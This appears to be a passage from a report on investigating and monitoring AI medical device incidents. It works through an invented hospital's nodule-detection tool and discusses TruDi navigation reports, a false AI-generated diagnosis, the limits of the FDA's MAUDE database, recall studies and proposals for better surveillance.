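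Errors by a language model are harder to reproduce because its output can vary between runs. If a note-taker invents a diagnosis in 5% of runs on the same recording, a single repeat has a 95% chance of not showing the error. Investigators would need 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* warns investigators not to evaluate the tool apart from the people and workflow around it. At the invented hospital, they also need to know why nobody tested the tool on the new machine before its first patient, even though the review calendar required it. They discover that the purchasing department recorded the machine as a like-for-like replacement and never told the clinical safety officer. The weekly count of marks could not have revealed the fault either, because smoothing removed only about one correct mark every two and a half weeks.

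This kind of investigation has no established method yet. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as at an early stage. It cites work by Mylius, who used language models to suggest causes from incident reports and arranged them in a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could produce it. This could help a team think of more possible causes, but a model given only the radiologists' three reports would have no information about the machine's smoothing.

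### Which entries to change

Pavard advises the team to check each incident against the hazard log to see whether the hazard was known and its scores were right. The team must also ask whether a control failed and whether the safety argument relied on a false assumption.

| Question | Answer at the invented hospital | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Was the hazard already listed? | Yes, as H1, but smoothing was not among its causes | The list of causes. A new hazard would need its own row and would cast doubt on the completeness of the log (Goal 7) |
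| Was its likelihood or severity too low? | The likelihood was too low for the new machine | The likelihood, the risk rating and the decision to accept the risk |
| Did a control fail? | Nobody tested the tool before the machine went into use | The controls and the evidence that they work |
| Was an assumption false? | The team had assumed that new X-rays would resemble those it had tested | The context, the goal that relied on the assumption and every goal above it |

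Sometimes the answer to all four questions is no. If the three misses had occurred months apart on different machines, the team could have added them to its counts and left the safety case unchanged.

Before the incident, row H1 in the hazard log already reflected the hospital's finding that radiologists catch only half of the unmarked nodules. The next table shows the parts of the row that change; the severity stays at "major".

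| Field | Before the incident | When the team finds the cause | After the fix passes its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible causes | A rib hides part of the nodule; a portable machine produces a poor image; the X-ray never reaches the tool | Adds: an X-ray machine smooths the image before the tool receives it | No further change |
| Controls for new machines | Staff test the tool before a machine goes into use | Adds: the tool is off for the new machine, and a second radiologist reads its X-rays | Replaces the temporary controls: the tool receives unsmoothed images and warns about untested settings; the purchasing form asks which safety cases a new machine affects |
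| Likelihood with the tool on | Medium (20 of 400 nodules missed a year) | High for the new machine (15 of 100); medium for the others (15 of 300) | Medium (about 20 of 400) |
| Risk rating with the tool on | 3 | 4 for the new machine; 3 for the others | 3 |
| Action and owner | None outstanding | Test the new machine: lead radiologist; add the warning: manufacturer | None outstanding |
| Hazard status | Closed | Open | Closed |

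The team has to rate the new machine separately. Across the whole hospital, radiologists would miss 30 of 400 nodules a year, which the team would still call "medium", so the score would stay at 3 even though misses on the new machine had tripled from 5 a year to 15. With a separate score of 4, the risk is unacceptable, and the hospital must keep the tool off for that machine until a control lowers the score.

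### Restoring the claim

Goal 3 in the hospital's argument was that the tool marks at least 90% of the nodules on its X-rays. If the hospital used the tool on smoothed images from the new machine, it would mark about 340 of 400 nodules, or 85%. Goal 3 is therefore false, and the clinical safety officer records Goals 2 and 1, which depend on it, as doubtful.

Sending the tool unsmoothed images is not enough to restore the claim, because the new machine may differ from the old one in other ways. The hospital needs results on confirmed nodules from the same model of machine, but its own machine will image only about 100 a year. The manufacturer can collect 200 sooner from other hospitals that use that model. If the tool marks 180 of them, its true sensitivity on that model is probably between 85% and 93%.

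This result supports a claim of at least 85%, but a claim of at least 90% would need 189 out of 200. The revision should give each type of machine its own figure in Goal 3 and check that the risk is still acceptable at the lower end of the range.

The hospital also needs new evidence for the radiologists' catch rate. They will still see smoothed images, which may hide small nodules from them too, so the hospital repeats its reader test with images from the new machine. It also has to check after each service visit that the tool still receives unsmoothed copies. Once the hospital has these results, the clinical safety officer can clear the warnings and issue a new version of the safety case report.

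### Corrective action, recall and warnings to other users

Other hospitals may have the same X-ray machine, so the manufacturer must decide whether to take field safety corrective action. The MHRA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the risk and the proposed action in detail. The action can include a software update, new instructions, advice on following up patients or a *recall*, which in British usage means returning the device to its supplier.

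For the invented tool, the manufacturer could immediately tell hospitals to switch it off for this model of machine or send it unsmoothed images, then release the update that warns about untested settings. The manufacturer should also advise hospitals to re-read recent X-rays, because the update won't help patients who have already gone home.

The field safety notice must not understate the risk. A notice saying that "performance may vary with image settings" would be true but nearly useless. A better one would name the machine and the setting, and state that in the manufacturer's tests the tool found 70% of nodules on smoothed images instead of 90%.

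If 12 other hospitals each image 100 nodules a year on this machine and only 9 confirm that they have acted, radiologists at the other three could miss 30 more nodules a year between them if those hospitals do nothing. The MHRA tells manufacturers to try another method of contact, such as a phone call or a visit, when the first one fails. The manufacturer's final report on the action should include evidence that it worked and, where possible, the share of users who confirmed that they had read and understood the notice. If a manufacturer fails to take proper corrective action, the MHRA will require a notice afterwards explaining what it did.

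Health software that is not a medical device has no such system. Safehand says that, all too often, one trust finds a serious defect and the supplier tells that trust how to work safely until the repair, but tells no other customer. It proposes that DCB0129 require suppliers to notify every affected organisation promptly. NHS England's focus groups also wanted the standards to strengthen monitoring after a system goes live.

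This gap affects AI note-takers that only transcribe. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that clinicians and the head of the Patients Association have raised concerns that these tools lack a safety net.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The invented hospital could find the cause of its incident because it had the images and could run them again. Outsiders have no such evidence about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on the market.

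Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared reports to the FDA before and after the change. The agency had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after injury to a major artery.

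Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. But Reuters does not give the number of operations in each period. If surgeons had used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed.

The two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and lowered its safety standards to release it quickly. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events happened, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

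Integra is right that the reports do not establish a cause, but they do not rule out the AI either. To find the cause, investigators would need each patient's scan, the positions the system displayed, the software version and a record of which AI features were on. They could then replay the operation with those features off. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points. An error in the displayed position of an instrument could therefore come from another part of the software.

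There is firm evidence of one position error. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns software version 2.3.1, which displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. In September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2, and not to return any curettes. The FDA lists the cause as a software design change and does not mention AI. This fault does not directly explain the two strokes, because both patients had earlier operations to widen the sinuses with a balloon.

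Whether AI was responsible matters a great deal in court but less at first in a safety case, because a wrong instrument position is the same hazard whichever part of the software produces it. Before the manufacturer knows the cause, it can review how likely the hazard is and add a temporary control, such as asking surgeons to check the display against a known landmark more often. It needs to know the cause to choose a permanent fix.

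### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In another case, a person noticed the error, but it still entered the patient's record. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who was invited to a diabetic eye screening even though he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they found a summary in his record by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health.

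The record appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It did not mention the tonsillitis, but described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines with doses. It gave the address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, called this a one-off human error. He said a staff member had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

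The reviewer found the error, but the software still let them save the wrong version. If the practice accepted the first explanation, it might overlook this and only remind staff to be careful. The hazard log should therefore treat finding an error and saving the correction as separate steps, each with its own control. For example, the software could ask for confirmation before it files the original version of an edited summary. It could also reject the name of a hospital that does not exist.

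These controls would not show where the text came from. The address looks like a placeholder, so Annie may have summarised a sample document instead of inventing a history from the tonsillitis letter. The manufacturer would fix the first problem by changing how the software handles documents, and the second by changing the model or its instructions. Someone would need the original input to determine which problem occurred.

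To contain the incident, the practice also needs to correct any copies of the entry that it sent to the screening service or elsewhere, because a false heart condition or list of medicines could mislead a doctor in an emergency. It could search every patient's record for "Health City", which would take minutes and might find other patients with the same fault.

### Where information is lost

The reviewer at the London practice found the error, but this did not prevent the false entry, and nobody noticed it again until a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. Staff who correct an AI error during a busy clinic may see no reason to report it, and the manufacturer then has no way of knowing it happened.

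Suppose the invented hospital had kept using the tool on smoothed images. Each year, the tool would leave 30 of 100 nodules unmarked on the new machine, and radiologists would notice 15 of those misses. If they reported one in three of the misses they noticed, the manufacturer would hear of five. If it assumed these were the only misses, it would calculate a sensitivity of 95%, although the true figure was 70%.

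More information can be lost between the hospital and the manufacturer. To protect the patient's privacy, a hospital may send a description without the image. It may also leave out the software version and the machine's settings. The manufacturer cannot then reproduce the error and may close the case as unexplained. Pavard notes that a problem reported by one organisation carries much less weight than the same problem reported by several, but a hospital usually cannot see what others have reported.

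The regulator may receive even less information, because MHRA guidance for organisations that use devices describes reporting safety concerns as essential but not legally required. Reuters notes that reports to the FDA often lack detail, that the agency removes trade secrets from them and that it sometimes receives several reports of one event. An investigator cannot recover the missing operating data from the TruDi reports.

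The invented hospital can prevent some of these losses by attaching a de-identified copy of the image, the software version and the machine settings to every report, and by giving the manufacturer and the MHRA the same incident number. It should keep the incident open in its own log until the manufacturer has explained the cause. If the manufacturer never does, the clinical safety officer should record the cause as unknown and decide whether the temporary controls are good enough to keep.

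## What the incident databases show and what they miss

Hospitals can search MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device reports, for problems others have had with an AI tool. Manufacturers send more than 95% of those reports, according to RAPS, so problems they never hear about rarely appear in the database. Researchers studying the entries on AI devices have learned as much about what the reports leave out as about the devices.

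### The reports on AI devices

In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues read 266 reports on machine learning devices from 2015 to 2021. They traced 93% of the events to the device or the data it received, and 7% to the way people used it. But problems with use were about four times as likely to have harmed a patient. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports and thought the AI might have played a part in 108 of them, about a quarter. They could not tell in another 148 because the reports contained too little information.

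In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these reports, 857 (91%) were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths. Malfunctions made up 77% of reports for devices without AI.

Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports. One is bioMérieux's machine for identifying microbes in patients' samples, and most of its 319 reports concern misidentified microbes. The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, with 275 reports, mainly about incorrect readings. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Neither is a radiology product like the invented nodule tool, even though most AI devices on the FDA's list are for radiology.

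Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their table contradicts this. The reports fall under 20 product codes (the FDA's labels for types of device), and the four largest codes contain 776 reports, or 82%. Babic and colleagues may have meant less than 5% of devices, which would be about 41. Either way, most AI devices have few reports or none.

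Many reports also lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices than for devices in general:

| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the paper's counts (610 of 943) give 65%. The missing locations matter most for an AI tool, because its accuracy depends on where people use it. If MAUDE contained ten reports of missed nodules, a reader could not tell whether they came from ten hospitals or from one hospital with an unusual X-ray machine. Manufacturers cannot always supply the missing details. In one case, the user of a glucose monitor refused to help DarioHealth look for the fault, and in another the user never replied.

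The category of a report can mislead too. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither description gives any reason to think the device contributed. A spouse told the company about each death. One death turned out to be unrelated to the device, and the other patient had many health problems.

Babic and colleagues make the same criticism of an injury report from HeartFlow, whose product analyses blood flow to the heart. A patient received a negative result, later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow found that an analyst had made a mistake and the software had worked correctly, so Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category. Their criticism is weaker here because user error also counts under the US reporting rules. The hazard log should list the analyst's mistake as a cause of false negatives.

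### Errors that no single report can show

Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can call this a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of none. But if the program gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong. This fault is visible only across the group, so a MAUDE report, which describes one event, can't show it.

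A report of one missed nodule cannot show whether the tool marks 90% of nodules or 70%, or whether it works worse for women than for men.

Some problems are never reported. If doctors in an emergency department find a tool unhelpful, they may stop looking at its output without telling the manufacturer. Babic and colleagues compare this with crime statistics, which record arrests but not undetected offences.

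Even a few reports can reveal a serious danger. The WAVE Clinical Platform lets staff monitor patients' heart rates and alarms remotely, and Babic and colleagues found only two reports about it. In both, the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but the same failure could seriously harm another patient. Ranking products by number of reports would put this one near the bottom, so a hospital has to read the descriptions.

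### Late reports and summary reports

US manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how often they meet this limit, using about 4.4 million reports on all kinds of device from September 2019 to December 2022. MedTech Dive gives the results:

| When the manufacturer reported | Share of reports |
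|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

Only 13.6% of the reports were demonstrably late. The headline figure of nearly one third also includes reports without valid dates, some of which may have arrived on time. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the average is a poor guide to any one company. A hospital would learn more by checking the dates on reports about the product it uses.

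A late report adds to a delay that is already long for diagnostic software. In the earlier example, the tool left a nodule unmarked in January 2026, and the manufacturer learned of the miss on 17 November. If the manufacturer took more than 180 days to report it, the FDA would not hear of it until after mid-May 2027, 16 months after the X-ray.

The number of reports can also differ from the number of events, because the FDA lets some manufacturers describe several events in one *summary report*. Under an earlier programme, manufacturers sent quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. They reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The FDA ended that programme in 2019, saying it wanted to be more open with the public.

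A November 2026 study in *The BMJ* found that manufacturers had come to rely more on summary reports. The FDA had continued to allow them through exemptions that it never made public, as Kenner (2026) explains in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer reported no identified problem with the device or its use. In 38%, it chose "insufficient information" to describe the device problem. Manufacturers also wrongly marked 11% of the reports as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

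The study covered medical devices in general. Some AI products qualify for a related arrangement that lets manufacturers group certain malfunctions, but not deaths or injuries. Of the 903 AI devices examined in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 552 were eligible, though their manufacturers may not have sent summaries. If the invented tool attached marks to the wrong patient 30 times, its manufacturer might report all 30 events in one entry, and someone counting entries would count them as one.

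### What recalls add

Recalls appear to be firmer evidence, because a manufacturer issues one only after accepting that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation.

Ren and colleagues examined whether clinical evidence was linked to recalls among 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 31 August 2024. By that date, manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation.

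| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to have been recalled as those with one. But recall rates also varied by product type. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of the standalone software, perhaps because hardware has more parts that can fail.

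When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences in a statistical model, the gap narrowed. For a typical radiology product with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study, 4.9% if it had none and 5.4% if that information was missing. The plausible ranges for all three estimates ran from less than 2% to more than 12%, so they overlap almost completely. The estimated recall rate was 39% higher for devices with missing information than for devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39, plausible range 0.84 to 3.52), but the range includes no difference. Ren and colleagues still counted this as evidence of higher risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher.

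Ren and colleagues' results on reported problems need similar care. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported problem of use. The researchers recorded whether anyone had reported a problem by the end of the study, even if the report came after the recall. They also searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for field safety notices. A manufacturer often publishes such a notice about the same fault that led to an American recall, so finding both does not show that one predicts the other.

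An association with recall also doesn't show that a product harmed more patients. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented tool tests it on smoothed images, learns that it finds only 70% of nodules and corrects the fault. The FDA might list this as a recall. A competitor that never ran the test would have no recall, although its tool could be more dangerous. People also have more chances to find faults in widely used products.

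RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a 2026 *JAMA* study of high-risk devices that treat patients, most of which do not use AI. Manufacturers had issued serious recalls for over a third of the devices approved in the past decade, and the study found no consistent features that set the recalled devices apart. A hospital should therefore ask for a device's clinical study for what it shows about accuracy, but not treat it as proof against recall. If the device has already been recalled, the hospital should find out what failed and whether its own version has the same fault.

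### Using the reports in a safety case

Incident reports are most useful for showing that a particular failure can happen. One clear description of an AI tool attaching results to the wrong patient is enough reason to add that hazard to the log. A search can also reveal causes the team had not considered, such as the expired test strips that led to a wrong result from DarioHealth's monitor. The search should include similar products.

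The reports cannot show how often a failure happens because, as with TruDi, nobody publishes how many times people used the product. Suppose MAUDE holds 50 reports on one nodule tool and 5 on another. If hospitals used the first on 5 million X-rays and the second on 100,000, the second has five times as many reports per X-ray. Even that comparison would be unreliable if one group of hospitals reported a larger share of missed nodules than the other.

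Most misses by AI tools probably go unreported, though nobody appears to have measured the share. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry* cites a government review which found that, in October 2008, US hospitals' own reporting systems captured about 14% of the adverse events their patients experienced. That figure covers all kinds of harm. The share of missed nodules reported to a manufacturer or regulator is likely to be lower, because a missed nodule looks the same as an ordinary clear X-ray until the patient becomes ill.

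### What a year without a report is worth

Radiologists at the invented hospital miss 20 nodules a year with the tool. Suppose that each miss has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a report. The hospital should then expect one report a year on average, but in some years it will have none:

probability of no report = e^(−missed nodules × share reported)

With 20 missed nodules a year, the probability of a year with no reports is e^(−1), or 37%. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, radiologists would miss 40 nodules, and the probability would be e^(−2), or 14%. The danger to patients would have doubled, yet about one year in seven would still pass without a report.

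A silent year is therefore weak evidence. If the hospital had thought beforehand that 20 and 40 misses were equally likely, it could now be about 73% confident in the lower figure. But this depends heavily on the share of misses that people report:

| Share reported | Chance of no report with 20 misses | Chance of no report with 40 misses | Yearly misses that would make a silent year unlikely (5%) |
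|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 6% | 0.3% | 21 |
| 1 in 20 | 37% | 14% | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 67% | 300 |

If 1 in 20 misses is reported, a year without reports is good evidence only that fewer than 60 nodules were missed. Radiologists would miss 80 without any tool, so the lack of reports shows little more than that the tool is probably better than none. If only 1 in 100 is reported, it doesn't show even that. The calculation also overstates the evidence, because it assumes every miss could be reported within the year, when many are discovered much later.

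A lack of reports is not necessarily more reassuring when more hospitals use a device. If 100 hospitals each missed 20 nodules a year and people reported 1 miss in 20, the manufacturer should receive about 100 reports a year. If it received none, the hospitals were most likely not reporting misses. The same reasoning applies to the database as a whole. Ren and colleagues found no MAUDE report for 851 of their 903 devices. Some of those devices may have had few users, and a search by name can miss reports, but it is hard to believe that none of the others ever gave a seriously wrong result.

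Ren and colleagues' data also show that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching MAUDE report or European safety notice, so a hospital relying on these public warnings would have received none for about half of the recalled products. The absence of warnings was still informative, since 2.7% of devices with neither a report nor a notice were recalled, compared with 27% of the rest.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that a fault is rare when the fault is obvious and people have a reason to report it. Suppose the tool attached marks to the wrong patient once in every 10,000 X-rays, and staff reported half of these errors. Ten hospitals the size of the one in the example would take 400,000 X-rays a year, which should produce about 40 errors and 20 reports. A year with no reports would then be strong evidence that the fault was much rarer than one in 10,000.

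The hypothetical hospital should therefore never cite "no incidents reported" as evidence that the tool marks 90% of nodules. Its quarterly counts and reader tests are much better evidence. If it mentions the lack of reports, it should also state how many X-rays the tool read, what share of misses it expects staff to report and how many misses could have occurred without being reported.

### The FDA's new reporting system

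In 2026 the FDA began to replace MAUDE. On 11 March it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on everything it regulates. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases. It planned to move device reports to AEMS by the end of May.

It is unclear whether the FDA met this date. In July, it still described the consolidation, which includes devices, as under way. Its open data service, openFDA, was still updating device report data in October, but the updates don't show which system the reports came from.

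AEMS could make the reports easier to study. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), it offers charts, product comparisons and data going back to 1986, while MAUDE's search covers only the last ten years. The law firm bases its description of AEMS on how the system works for drugs. The FDA also intends to publish reports almost immediately instead of every quarter. This would shorten the public's wait after a report is filed, but it would not prevent a manufacturer from filing six months late.

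The new system, AEMS, leaves manufacturers' reporting duties unchanged, although the FDA has withdrawn some of the codes they use. It therefore won't supply the missing locations or the number of uses. Charts may make the data easier to misread, since a line could rise because of more harm, more users or more diligent reporting. Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS* notes that the FDA warns users of the system that a report does not prove the product caused the event.

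Madris Kinard, chief executive of the data company Device Events, told MedTech Dive that the FDA must keep the written description in each device report when it moves the data. Keeping these descriptions is essential for AI devices. Babic and colleagues could tell that the two deaths were probably unrelated to the glucose monitor only because they read the descriptions.

### Proposals for better data

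Babic and colleagues propose adding information specific to AI. Every three months, manufacturers would tell the FDA whether they had significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use had changed. They would also check whether the product gave similar patients similar results, and report its performance for different groups. This would capture faults that appear only across many patients. Hospitals would have to supply some of the information, because a manufacturer may not know, for example, that a hospital has bought a new X-ray machine.

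Individual reports also need better fields. A missed nodule would probably be filed under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", along with wrong readings from devices that don't use AI. That code is the most common in a set of openFDA counts, with 250,506 entries. A separate code would help researchers find the missed nodule, but new fields won't help if people leave them blank, as they do with existing ones. The software should fill in its own version, the time of the run and the machine's settings, and leave staff to describe what happened to the patient.

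Babic and colleagues also suggest having someone independent investigate serious injuries and deaths before the manufacturer files a report, so that the categories are more reliable. This could do harm, because an investigation can take months and the FDA needs early reports to notice a cluster. Reporting first and correcting the entry afterwards would be safer.

The legal scholar Sara Gerke has suggested labels for medical AI like those on food. A label could state which patients and machines the manufacturer tested the tool on, so it could warn hospitals whose patients or machines are different, but it cannot show that the tool has begun to fail since then.

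Usage counts would be the easiest improvement for software, which can record each run automatically. The manufacturer could give the FDA the number of X-rays read by each version in each quarter. Companies might object that this reveals their sales, but the FDA could publish ranges instead of exact numbers. The counts would be most useful for comparing versions of one product at the same hospitals, where reporting habits are less likely to change. If reports rose from 10 to 30 per million X-rays after an update, the manufacturer would have good reason to investigate. A low rate would still not prove that the tool was safe, because usage counts don't reveal misses that nobody reported.

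*Active surveillance* addresses that problem because researchers look for harm in data that hospitals already collect, without waiting for someone to file a report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) reports that an editorial published with Everhart and colleagues' study calls active surveillance essential to making devices safer and MAUDE a useful addition to it.

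For the invented tool, researchers would link its log to later CT scans and cancer records, then check the earlier X-rays of patients with a new diagnosis. If this found 70% of the missed nodules, the hospital would learn of about 14 a year instead of one. If misses doubled, it would find about 28, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. The FDA's contract with ECRI to monitor AI devices across hospitals could become a step toward this kind of follow-up.

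Active surveillance takes more work than the other proposals. Hospitals have to record which version of the tool read each X-ray, and researchers need lawful access to patients' records and time to review old images. Researchers would still have to wait for a later diagnosis.
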